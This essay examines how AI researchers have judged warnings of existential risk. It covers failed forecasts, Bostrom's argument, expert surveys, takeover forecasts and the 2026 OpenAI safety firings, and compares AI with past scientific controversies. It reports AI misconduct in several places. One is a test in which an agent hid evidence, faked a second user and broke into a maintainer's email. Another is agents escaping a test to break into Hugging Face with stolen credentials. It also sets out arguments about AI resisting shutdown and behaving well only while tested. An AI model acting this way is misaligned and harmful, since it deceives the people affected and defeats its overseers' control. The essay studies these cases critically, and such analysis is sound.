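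### The promises that failed

By the time warnings about AI became common again, researchers had been embarrassed for decades by their own failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. Lederberg recalled similar promises from the 1950s about translating Russian and managing factories. Computers had since become a million times more powerful at handling information, but the promises had still failed because nobody understood the tasks well enough. He thought the wiser researchers should have learned to stop forecasting.

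In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed a book by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two AI companies, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum and McCorduck promoted a coming revolution in computing and complained, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that most American intellectuals "haven't the faintest idea what's happening". Within a few years the market for the products of companies like Feigenbaum's had collapsed. Researchers call such periods of lost funding and reputation "AI winters".

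The AI winters left the field suspicious of big claims about either the promise or the dangers of AI. Galanos says in a talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, that researchers in the older, rule-based tradition remembered the winters and often criticised stories of existential risk. Neural network specialists had for a time avoided the term "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic hopes.

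The machines gave little cause for alarm. In 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency offered a prize to any driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best one traveled less than eight miles. In the agency's 2015 robot contest, several machines fell over while trying to open a door or climb out of a car. Researchers who struggled daily to make such systems work had good reason to doubt people who had never built one but thought machines might conquer the world.

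Fiction made the warnings harder to take seriously as well. Muehlhauser (2012) lists a 1921 play in which robots kill all but one human, and a 1947 story in which machines ordered to protect people take over their lives. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. But a danger can appear in a novel and still be real, as H. G. Wells's atomic bombs were. Failed forecasts are good evidence against a claim that powerful AI will arrive soon, but they provide very little evidence about what would happen once it did.

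### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and overpopulation on Mars

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no degree, co-founded an institute to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He soon decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had helped find the flaw in the collider argument, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

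Bostrom argued that a machine could in principle become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly if it could improve its own design. High intelligence would not by itself give it good goals. It would usually have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. These aims are Samuel's subsidiary intentions, in a machine strong enough to act on them. Bostrom added that a machine that understood its situation might behave well until it was too strong to stop.

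That last step gave researchers a serious scientific complaint. If a safe machine and a dangerous one would both behave well when tested, then

P(good behaviour | dangerous) ≈ P(good behaviour | safe),

and by Goldman's condition good behaviour tells nobody which kind of machine they have. A warning that no test can count against is an uncomfortable thing to ask an engineer to work on. (The same equation means that passing the tests is no reassurance either.) Other parts of the argument were easier to test on a small scale, as the boat race showed, but in 2014 Bostrom could offer few experiments.

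Some critics addressed the argument itself. In a long debate in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson, who had once worked in AI research, told Yudkowsky that progress would come from many small improvements spread over many organisations, so a single project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest. By 2022 the evidence favoured Hanson on that point, since the strongest systems needed thousands of chips and several companies had comparable ones. But outsiders could also underestimate the speed of progress. Bostrom had guessed that programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade, and within two years one beat Lee Sedol, among the best players alive.

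The best-known reply came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu and previously the leader of Google's deep-learning project. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In his view, it might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet.

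Ng did not question anyone's competence, but he gave no calculation for his "hundreds of years" and did not address Bostrom's account of the harm. By the end of 2022, when anyone could ask a program for an essay or working computer code, that estimate already looked far too long. It is sensible to put off problems that nobody can work on, but there was useful work to do in 2015, and a few researchers were starting on it.

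In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project known as AI100, published its first report. The panel of 17, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, looked ahead to 2030 and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to soon. The panel at least named a development to watch for, as Landau had done for nuclear energy. But by ruling out only an imminent threat, it avoided the question raised by Bostrom, who had not said that the danger was imminent. The panel also warned that public fear might lead to missteps that slowed AI or drove it underground, which resembles what Gieryn calls the protection of autonomy.

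### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. In *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, he complained that Bostrom relied on a survey with poorly chosen respondents, many of them attendees of conferences on human-level AI or the philosophy of AI. The criticism was fair. One of the survey's four groups was the 100 most-cited AI researchers, but only 29 of them answered.

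Etzioni surveyed the leading researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had named as fellows. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought it would be achieved. Of the 193 fellows, 80 (41%) replied. The respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, who later changed his mind about the danger.

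| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92.5% of the fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline contained the further claim that the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

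Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that November. They noted that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, who often reminded colleagues of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom might have given the same answer, since he had written that the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell added that the problem Wiener had stated clearly in 1960 was still unsolved.

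They were right, and the form of the question in Etzioni's survey made the problem worse, because each fellow could choose only one answer. Someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years", yet a 30% chance is enough to justify preparing. The survey was good evidence that few leading researchers expected superintelligence before 2041, but it did not rebut Bostrom. One of the anonymous comments Etzioni printed with it dismissed Bostrom as a "professional scare monger".

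### Krueger's account

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, knew the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before he entered the field, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. In his 2023 article *Facing AI extinction*, he writes that after ten years he had come to think the main reasons were cultural and historical. By his account, several rounds of hype had ended in disappointment, so most researchers turned to narrower tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction, though in his experience the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

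Krueger gives an example of one such argument, that people would stay in charge because AI is only a tool. But many people might use a system with a 99% chance of making them rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. By Kent's method, a 1% risk to eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, nearly all among people who had no say in whether the system was used.

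This is one man's testimony, and he already believed in the danger. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues provides a partial check. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some of those who replied were shown a summary of Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals. About 70% of them thought the problem it described was at least moderately important, and only 11% said it was not real. This fits Krueger's view that much of the resistance came from people who had not heard the argument, though the researchers who did not reply may have been more sceptical. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on than others in AI at the time, which was a milder form of Ng's position.

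## Who counts as an expert on AI risk since 2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google after ten years so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. AI researchers had often answered such warnings by saying that the people giving them had never built anything. That objection didn't apply to Hinton, who had helped develop the way neural networks learn and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

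Later that month Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign, and told the BBC in June that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

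A novice could no longer rely on credentials to decide whom to believe, because the three prizewinners disagreed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) illustrates the range of views with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

Hinton's change of mind still deserved extra weight because he had spent his career trying to make neural networks more intelligent and had little to gain from deciding that this was dangerous. The same reasoning applied to the biologists who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria and then changed their minds. After 2023, it was no longer reasonable to reject the warning just because it came from outsiders, though Hinton's support did not show how large the danger was.

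### The Hinton Lectures of November 2026

Hinton now hosts a yearly public lecture series in Toronto. In November 2026 he told the audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. According to Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

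Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, began his lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world as people do now, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

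A week later he gave a podcast interview, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, summarises. He said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. These figures are roughly consistent. If the risk is the same each year, r, then even odds over three years mean that

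(1 − r)³ = 0.5,

which makes r about 21%. But consistency doesn't make them accurate. They are one man's judgement, and nothing like the white-dwarf calculation lies behind them.

Christiano gave reasons. In October 2026, AI systems had produced a burst of new mathematics that he thought surpassed the previous decade's progress. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, which resembles mathematics but is messier and needs more computing power. AI systems might then speed up the design of their own successors.

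He also described a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid the evidence, invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. In 2014 Bostrom had few experiments showing that a machine might treat people as obstacles, so this test is an important addition to the evidence. The test shows that an agent can deceive people to complete a task, though taking over from governments would require far more ability than fooling one programmer.

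Christiano is hard to place as an insider or an outsider. He advises the US government on AI standards, runs a non-profit research centre, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's safety committee. He said he spoke as a private citizen. He also wants AI companies to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and admitted that few people share this view. A board member who asks a company to pause its main work is more believable than one who only warns about the future. But Christiano has also worked on AI risk for years, and people who do that probably found the risk convincing from the start.

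### How each group questions the others

LeCun and other researchers who see little danger say that people who fear a takeover wrongly attribute human ambitions to machines. They argue that humans evolved to want dominance, and that engineers need not build that desire into a computer. Samuel told Wiener much the same thing in 1960, and the reply is still that a machine can harm people without wanting to dominate them. The agent on GitHub, for example, probably had no such desire, but deceiving the maintainer helped it finish its task.

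Scholars of AI ethics study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about loans or policing. Many of them object that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is hurting today. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Some engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system.

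The distraction argument could be correct about budgets, but it doesn't show whether the catastrophe is likely. Those who make it also need evidence that one kind of work displaces the other. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, so safety had not crowded ethics out of academic publishing. Ministers and donors may have divided their attention less evenly.

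Some critics combine arguments with insults. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) calls ideas about superintelligence "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality" and doubts the psychological maturity of people in the technology industry. Neither remark is about what a machine would do. Grba also objects that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise, although Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes. Grba's better point is that plans to align AI with "human values" often assume people agree on what those are. A machine that reliably did what one government or company wanted might still be a disaster for everyone else.

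Open attacks like this are rare in research papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile, with the hostile ones coming more often from the ethics side. Most of the disengagement was probably not a deliberate snub, since a paper on measuring bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Still, researchers who seldom read the other side's work will rarely correct its mistakes.

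They also seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side, though about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both sides.

Part of the dispute is over what the term "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple definition that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the definition fits poorly with how people in AI safety describe their field.

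Company leaders mostly agree that the danger is real, but use it to support their own authority. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes them as warning of catastrophe and then arguing that responsible companies must build the technology before irresponsible ones do. Tyndall described science to one audience as practical and to another as pure. AI executives similarly present their products as dangerous when explaining why careful people should be in charge, and as useful and manageable when selling them. Like Tyndall, they may sincerely believe both descriptions.

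### Do extinction warnings serve the industry?

AI executives say their product might kill everyone, and some critics think this helps them as much as it helped tobacco companies to say there was no proof that smoking was harmful and to pay for more research.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) directly compares the AI industry to the tobacco industry, beginning with the cigarette makers' meeting at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that talk of future catastrophe makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and makes the companies look like the only ones who can control what they have made.

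His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, which threatened the companies' profits. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

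Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, made a similar accusation in October 2023. He said large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring in regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Kayser-Bril, however, thinks the warnings help companies avoid regulation. A company might want some rules and not others, but it is difficult to test a theory of motives that can explain either outcome.

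Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely, which did not fit the idea of a corporate plot. The idea also fits poorly with the history, since Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave their warnings long before any company was selling chatbots. The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, also put extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so the talk of extreme risk did not simply let them escape regulation.

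Historians know from company memos that cigarette makers manufactured doubt. Kayser-Bril has no such documents for AI and doesn't claim to. He thinks the executives probably each saw that the story was useful, without agreeing on a plan.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching draft papers for anything unflattering. These accounts count against the idea that companies welcome every frightening statement. Companies may tolerate a general warning about superintelligence from their chief executive but not a specific finding about a model they are selling. If so, outsiders should pay much more attention to such findings.

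The accusation is a good reason to give little weight to what executives say about extinction. A warning they would give whether or not it was true is not evidence, just as the cigarette makers' denials were not. But ignoring their warnings leaves the case for worrying exactly as strong as it was before they spoke.

### How the AI safety community keeps people out

AI safety researchers, whom others excluded for years, have since set some of their own limits on who counts as an expert. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Its members share an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. The community sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research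 papers and prize competitions. A student can discover the subject in a reading group, find a job through the community's advisers, and then read research that other members have posted on its forums.

Transformer gives examples of how this keeps critics at a distance. To join the Alignment Forum, a leading site for discussing the research, a person must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on the subject professionally is not enough. Much of the funding comes from a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual machine-learning conferences, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

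They also had reasons that outsiders might accept. Most academics had treated them as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, so they had to build their own institutions. Journals are also slow for AI research, where three months is a long time. But a closed community can come to believe things on weak evidence. Some researchers have compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in chimpanzees were too ready to see it. The same researchers note that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers on scheming.

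Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of outside checking in ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None of the ten cited an independent replication, audit or attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and the test is harsh because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself. Nine of the ten did include a serious discussion of their limitations.

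Ahmed and colleagues' description gives a reason to put less weight on the community's agreement about AI, though it does not show that the community is wrong. Under Goldman's condition, fifty researchers who learned the argument from the same book and depend on the same donor add much less support for it than fifty who reached it separately.

Pressure can also keep criticism out of journals. Ahmed's study appeared in a journal's special issue. According to a passage from that issue quoted by Tech Policy Press, the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If that is right, the absence of criticism in computer science journals is also weak evidence.

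### Two surveys and two pictures

Surveys might seem a fairer guide than famous names, but two recent ones appear to give opposite results.

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and got 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew various concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that gathering resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

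He also asked whether they agreed with a list of statements in which "AGI" meant AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
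| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

The 63% figure suggests that many researchers had rejected, or never considered, an argument they didn't know. That fits Krueger's experience. But the figure may overstate their ignorance. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves, which is much of what the term means, so some evidently knew the idea without knowing its name. And 43% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in machine learning.

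Field found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned, and concluded that safety researchers should explain the basics better. Better explanations may help, but the lack of concern could instead be what causes the unfamiliarity. People who are alarmed when they first hear about the danger are likely to read more about it, and so learn the vocabulary, than people who find it implausible. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

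A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The ranking depends partly on how finely one divides the answers. Karanam's list has separate entries for existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to at most 12%, which would put them above malicious use. But the various kinds of misuse should then be merged too, and those come to nearly 25%. Worry about losing control of AI was a minority view whether or not the answers are merged.

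The wording of the questions explains most of the difference between the surveys. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and all see misinformation spreading every day. If asked what worries them most, they might all answer misinformation, and existential risk would score zero, but it would score 100% if they were asked whether the chance of extinction is at least 10%. Field cites a survey in which the group AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers for probabilities, and roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%.

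It is also easy to agree that researchers "should be concerned" about something. At least a fifth of Field's respondents must have done so while also agreeing that people overstate the risk, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. The UCL question shows what researchers are thinking about. A question about probabilities is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it shows how likely they think the harm is.

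Only about one in ten people Field contacted replied, and those who did may have cared more about the subject than the rest. Both surveys also came before the events of 2026 that alarmed Christiano.

### Does building AI make someone an expert on its risks?

All these surveys assume that people who build AI are the right people to ask. They know how training works and what current systems can do, so they can rule out many bad arguments. But Navaie points out that making a system capable and showing that it is safe are different tasks. An engineer can show that a system is able to do something by getting it to do it, but showing that it will never do something terrible requires ruling out behaviour that may not have appeared in any test.

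The two tasks also have different standards. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time would impress most AI researchers, but over a million tasks it would fail a thousand times. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think anyone could calculate such a figure for AI, because there is too little data and a capable system might behave well only while people are testing it. Even so, researchers who have spent their careers raising average scores are poorly prepared to think about rare failures.

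The few safety researchers in Field's survey knew the safety concepts better than other respondents, but were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning.

Who counts as an expert depends on the claim, as it did with Patterson and lead. When Hinton says that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligent system, his opinion is valuable because he would probably have heard of a working method. He also argued in Toronto that nature has few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. That is an analogy from biology, and inventing learning methods for neural networks gives him no special authority on it. Christiano's forecast depends partly on whether governments will slow AI down, which a political scientist might judge better than he or Hinton would. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is not a technical question.

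### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can check few of these claims without help from people inside the companies. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen passwords and other credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

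About a month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 9 October, gives both accounts of the firings. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

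OpenAI has not published details of the firings. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings with METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.

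Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on a shared promise to keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and that senior staff supported the work. All three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

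Neither side disputes that Wang opened the email or that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders as part of their work. They disagree about whether this broke the rules, and the researchers say that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written at the time. An employer may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but outsiders cannot tell which side is right without the details.

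As with Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore, the effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right. Even if OpenAI's reasons were proper, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may tell outside evaluators less.

OpenAI had already lost many of its critics. By August 2024, about half of its safety staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who left that year, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Among those who remained, 394 employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development.

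Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. They also asked it to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Christiano now sits on the Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies they addressed.

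## What the earlier cases imply for disputes over AI risk

People who cannot see inside AI companies often argue from history. Those who trust the researchers cite the false alarm over colliders, while those who distrust them cite cigarettes. Comparing all six earlier cases makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones.

| Case | Who warned | The field's reply | The field's stake | Could a test settle it before serious harm? | Outcome |
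|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle colliders | Mostly outsiders | Mainly rebuttal | Its largest experiments | Yes, using cosmic rays and old stars | False alarm |
| Smoking | Medical researchers | Some rebuttal, then manufactured doubt | Cigarette sales; little for most doctors | No, the best evidence was smokers' deaths | True |
| Recombinant DNA | Insiders, then other biologists and residents | Mainly rebuttal, with some dismissal of laypeople | Freedom to do research, later patents and companies | Largely, using weakened bacteria and mice | False alarm about epidemics |
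| Nuclear energy | Szilard, a physicist | Rebuttal for known reactions, some dismissal | Reputation and open publication | Yes, once fission was known | True |
| Fallout | Geneticists and a chemist | Both | The weapons programme | No, the harm was too small to detect | Probably true |
| Ozone | Chemists | Both | Aircraft and CFC sales | Only in part | True for CFCs; real but overstated for aircraft |

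Specialists were right to reject the main fear in two cases, colliders and recombinant DNA. Both times they tested the critics' account of the harm under conditions that favoured it, and either test could have shown that the critics were right. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes never evaporate, and the team at the National Institutes of Health gave mice bacteria containing a virus's entire DNA.

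Every field had a stake in its own technology, so having one does not distinguish correct rejections from wrong ones. Offering a rebuttal does not distinguish them either. Fisher on smoking, Furth on fallout and Goldsmith on aircraft all gave serious scientific answers, but none of them had evidence that would have looked clearly different if the warning were true. The critics' standing is a poor guide too, since some of the best-qualified biologists in the world raised the false alarm about recombinant DNA. Nuclear energy also had a decisive test, and the result favoured Szilard.

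Six cases can prove very little. Suppose that some irrelevant feature happens to be present in two of the six. There are 15 ways to choose two cases from six, so the feature has a one in 15 chance of matching the two correct rejections exactly. Someone who tries ten such features has about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match:

1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

The cases are also famous, so anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each dispute ended and may be tempted to call the winners' replies rebuttals and the losers' replies dismissals. The table is useful for deciding what to ask about AI, but it can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

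### Where AI fits in the table

Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent in terms of who gave the warning, because some of that field's founders also warned about its risks. But Berg and his colleagues won agreement to a pause within months, and within five years biologists had experiments that resolved their main fear. AI researchers have not agreed on a pause or on a way to test for the risks.

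AI researchers' replies to the warnings have varied in quality. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article, Russell lists several that he had read or heard at conferences. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and another was that no machine has ever killed millions of people. Neither has any bearing on what a machine might do if it could make plans and carry them out. Russell also criticised the AI100 panel for writing, without giving an argument, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against attack. He may be right about the panel's motives, but that would not show that its claim was false.

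More is at stake than in the earlier cases, and the companies' behavior is stranger. The makers of cigarettes and CFCs denied the harm, whereas several AI companies warn of catastrophe and keep building the technology. Some critics think the warnings help the companies attract money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence for this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because it made investors keener and other people more worried.

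AI researchers have no calculation comparable to the cosmic-ray argument for collider safety, because there are no natural examples of machines more intelligent than people. Engineers can test today's models, but the results may not hold for a more capable model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

With AI, there may also be no chance to correct a mistake. Governments strengthened the ozone treaty after the hole appeared, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) attribute the risk to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an advanced AI system. If AI systems took control, people might no longer be able to negotiate a similar response.

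### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell often uses nuclear physics to argue for early preparation. He told senators that Rutherford called atomic power moonshine one day and Szilard invented the chain reaction the next, and concluded that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

Russell's version leaves out Rutherford's qualification about present knowledge and makes Szilard's success look quicker than it was, since none of the reactions Szilard proposed in the next five years would have worked. Still, the comparison supports Russell's main point that a leading expert's doubt is weak evidence against a technology that may depend on a discovery nobody has made. In 2023, Russell noted that language models could not reliably add long numbers, and he thought machines needed several breakthroughs before they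 could match people at everything. Anyone who had treated the trouble with addition as a lasting limit would have been badly wrong about the models' mathematical ability by 2026.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is a much weaker reason to expect machines to escape control, because the bomb did what its builders wanted. The closer parallel is the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which was also a fear that a machine would do something its makers did not intend. Physicists could check this fear by calculation, and it was false.

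Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares prefer the story of Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction and then put the chance at ten per cent. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they take the story to show that a person can sometimes see a drastic change coming before others do, and that even a great expert's first intuition about such a change may be worthless. They also say it does not mean that every remote danger deserves attention.

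They also answer people who defend Fermi by arguing, much as Frisch had, that the Earth had never blown up in a natural chain reaction. They rightly call this defence weak. But they are too hard on the ten per cent estimate, which was reasonable at the time, even though Fermi was wrong to ignore it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also skip the discovery of fission, which came between Szilard's idea in 1933 and his conversation with Fermi in 1939. Physicists who doubted Szilard's particular schemes before that discovery were correct, but afterwards a single measurement could show whether he was right. People who compare AI to nuclear energy should therefore say which year in that history they think AI today resembles, and what measurement would settle the dispute.

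One possible measure is how much AI speeds up the design of better AI. If each improvement led to a larger one, progress could run away, as a nuclear chain reaction does when k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is above 1. People could use this measure to judge how fast AI was becoming more capable, but not whether it would obey them.

### Looms, myths and spam filters

Sceptics of AI risk also appeal to history. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, who said that people have been scared "at the rise of every technology innovation", from weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to those who now fear killer robots.

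By Goldman's condition, the list of past panics is a good argument against counting fear as evidence. If people are afraid of every new technology, their fear of AI does not help anyone tell whether AI is dangerous. But the list gives no reason to reject a specific account of how the harm would happen. It also leaves out leaded petrol and CFCs, which people were right to worry about. And, as with the colliders, it could never include a technology that killed everyone.

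In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) compared the fear of AI to religion and argued that people had attached a version of the Frankenstein story to useful but ordinary techniques. Translation software, for example, seemed intelligent only because it drew on examples from millions of human translators, who were not paid for them. That was a fair description of the software of 2014, and his complaint about payment does not depend on how capable machines become. His claim that AI was "a fake thing" looks wrong now that AI systems prove theorems no person had proved before.

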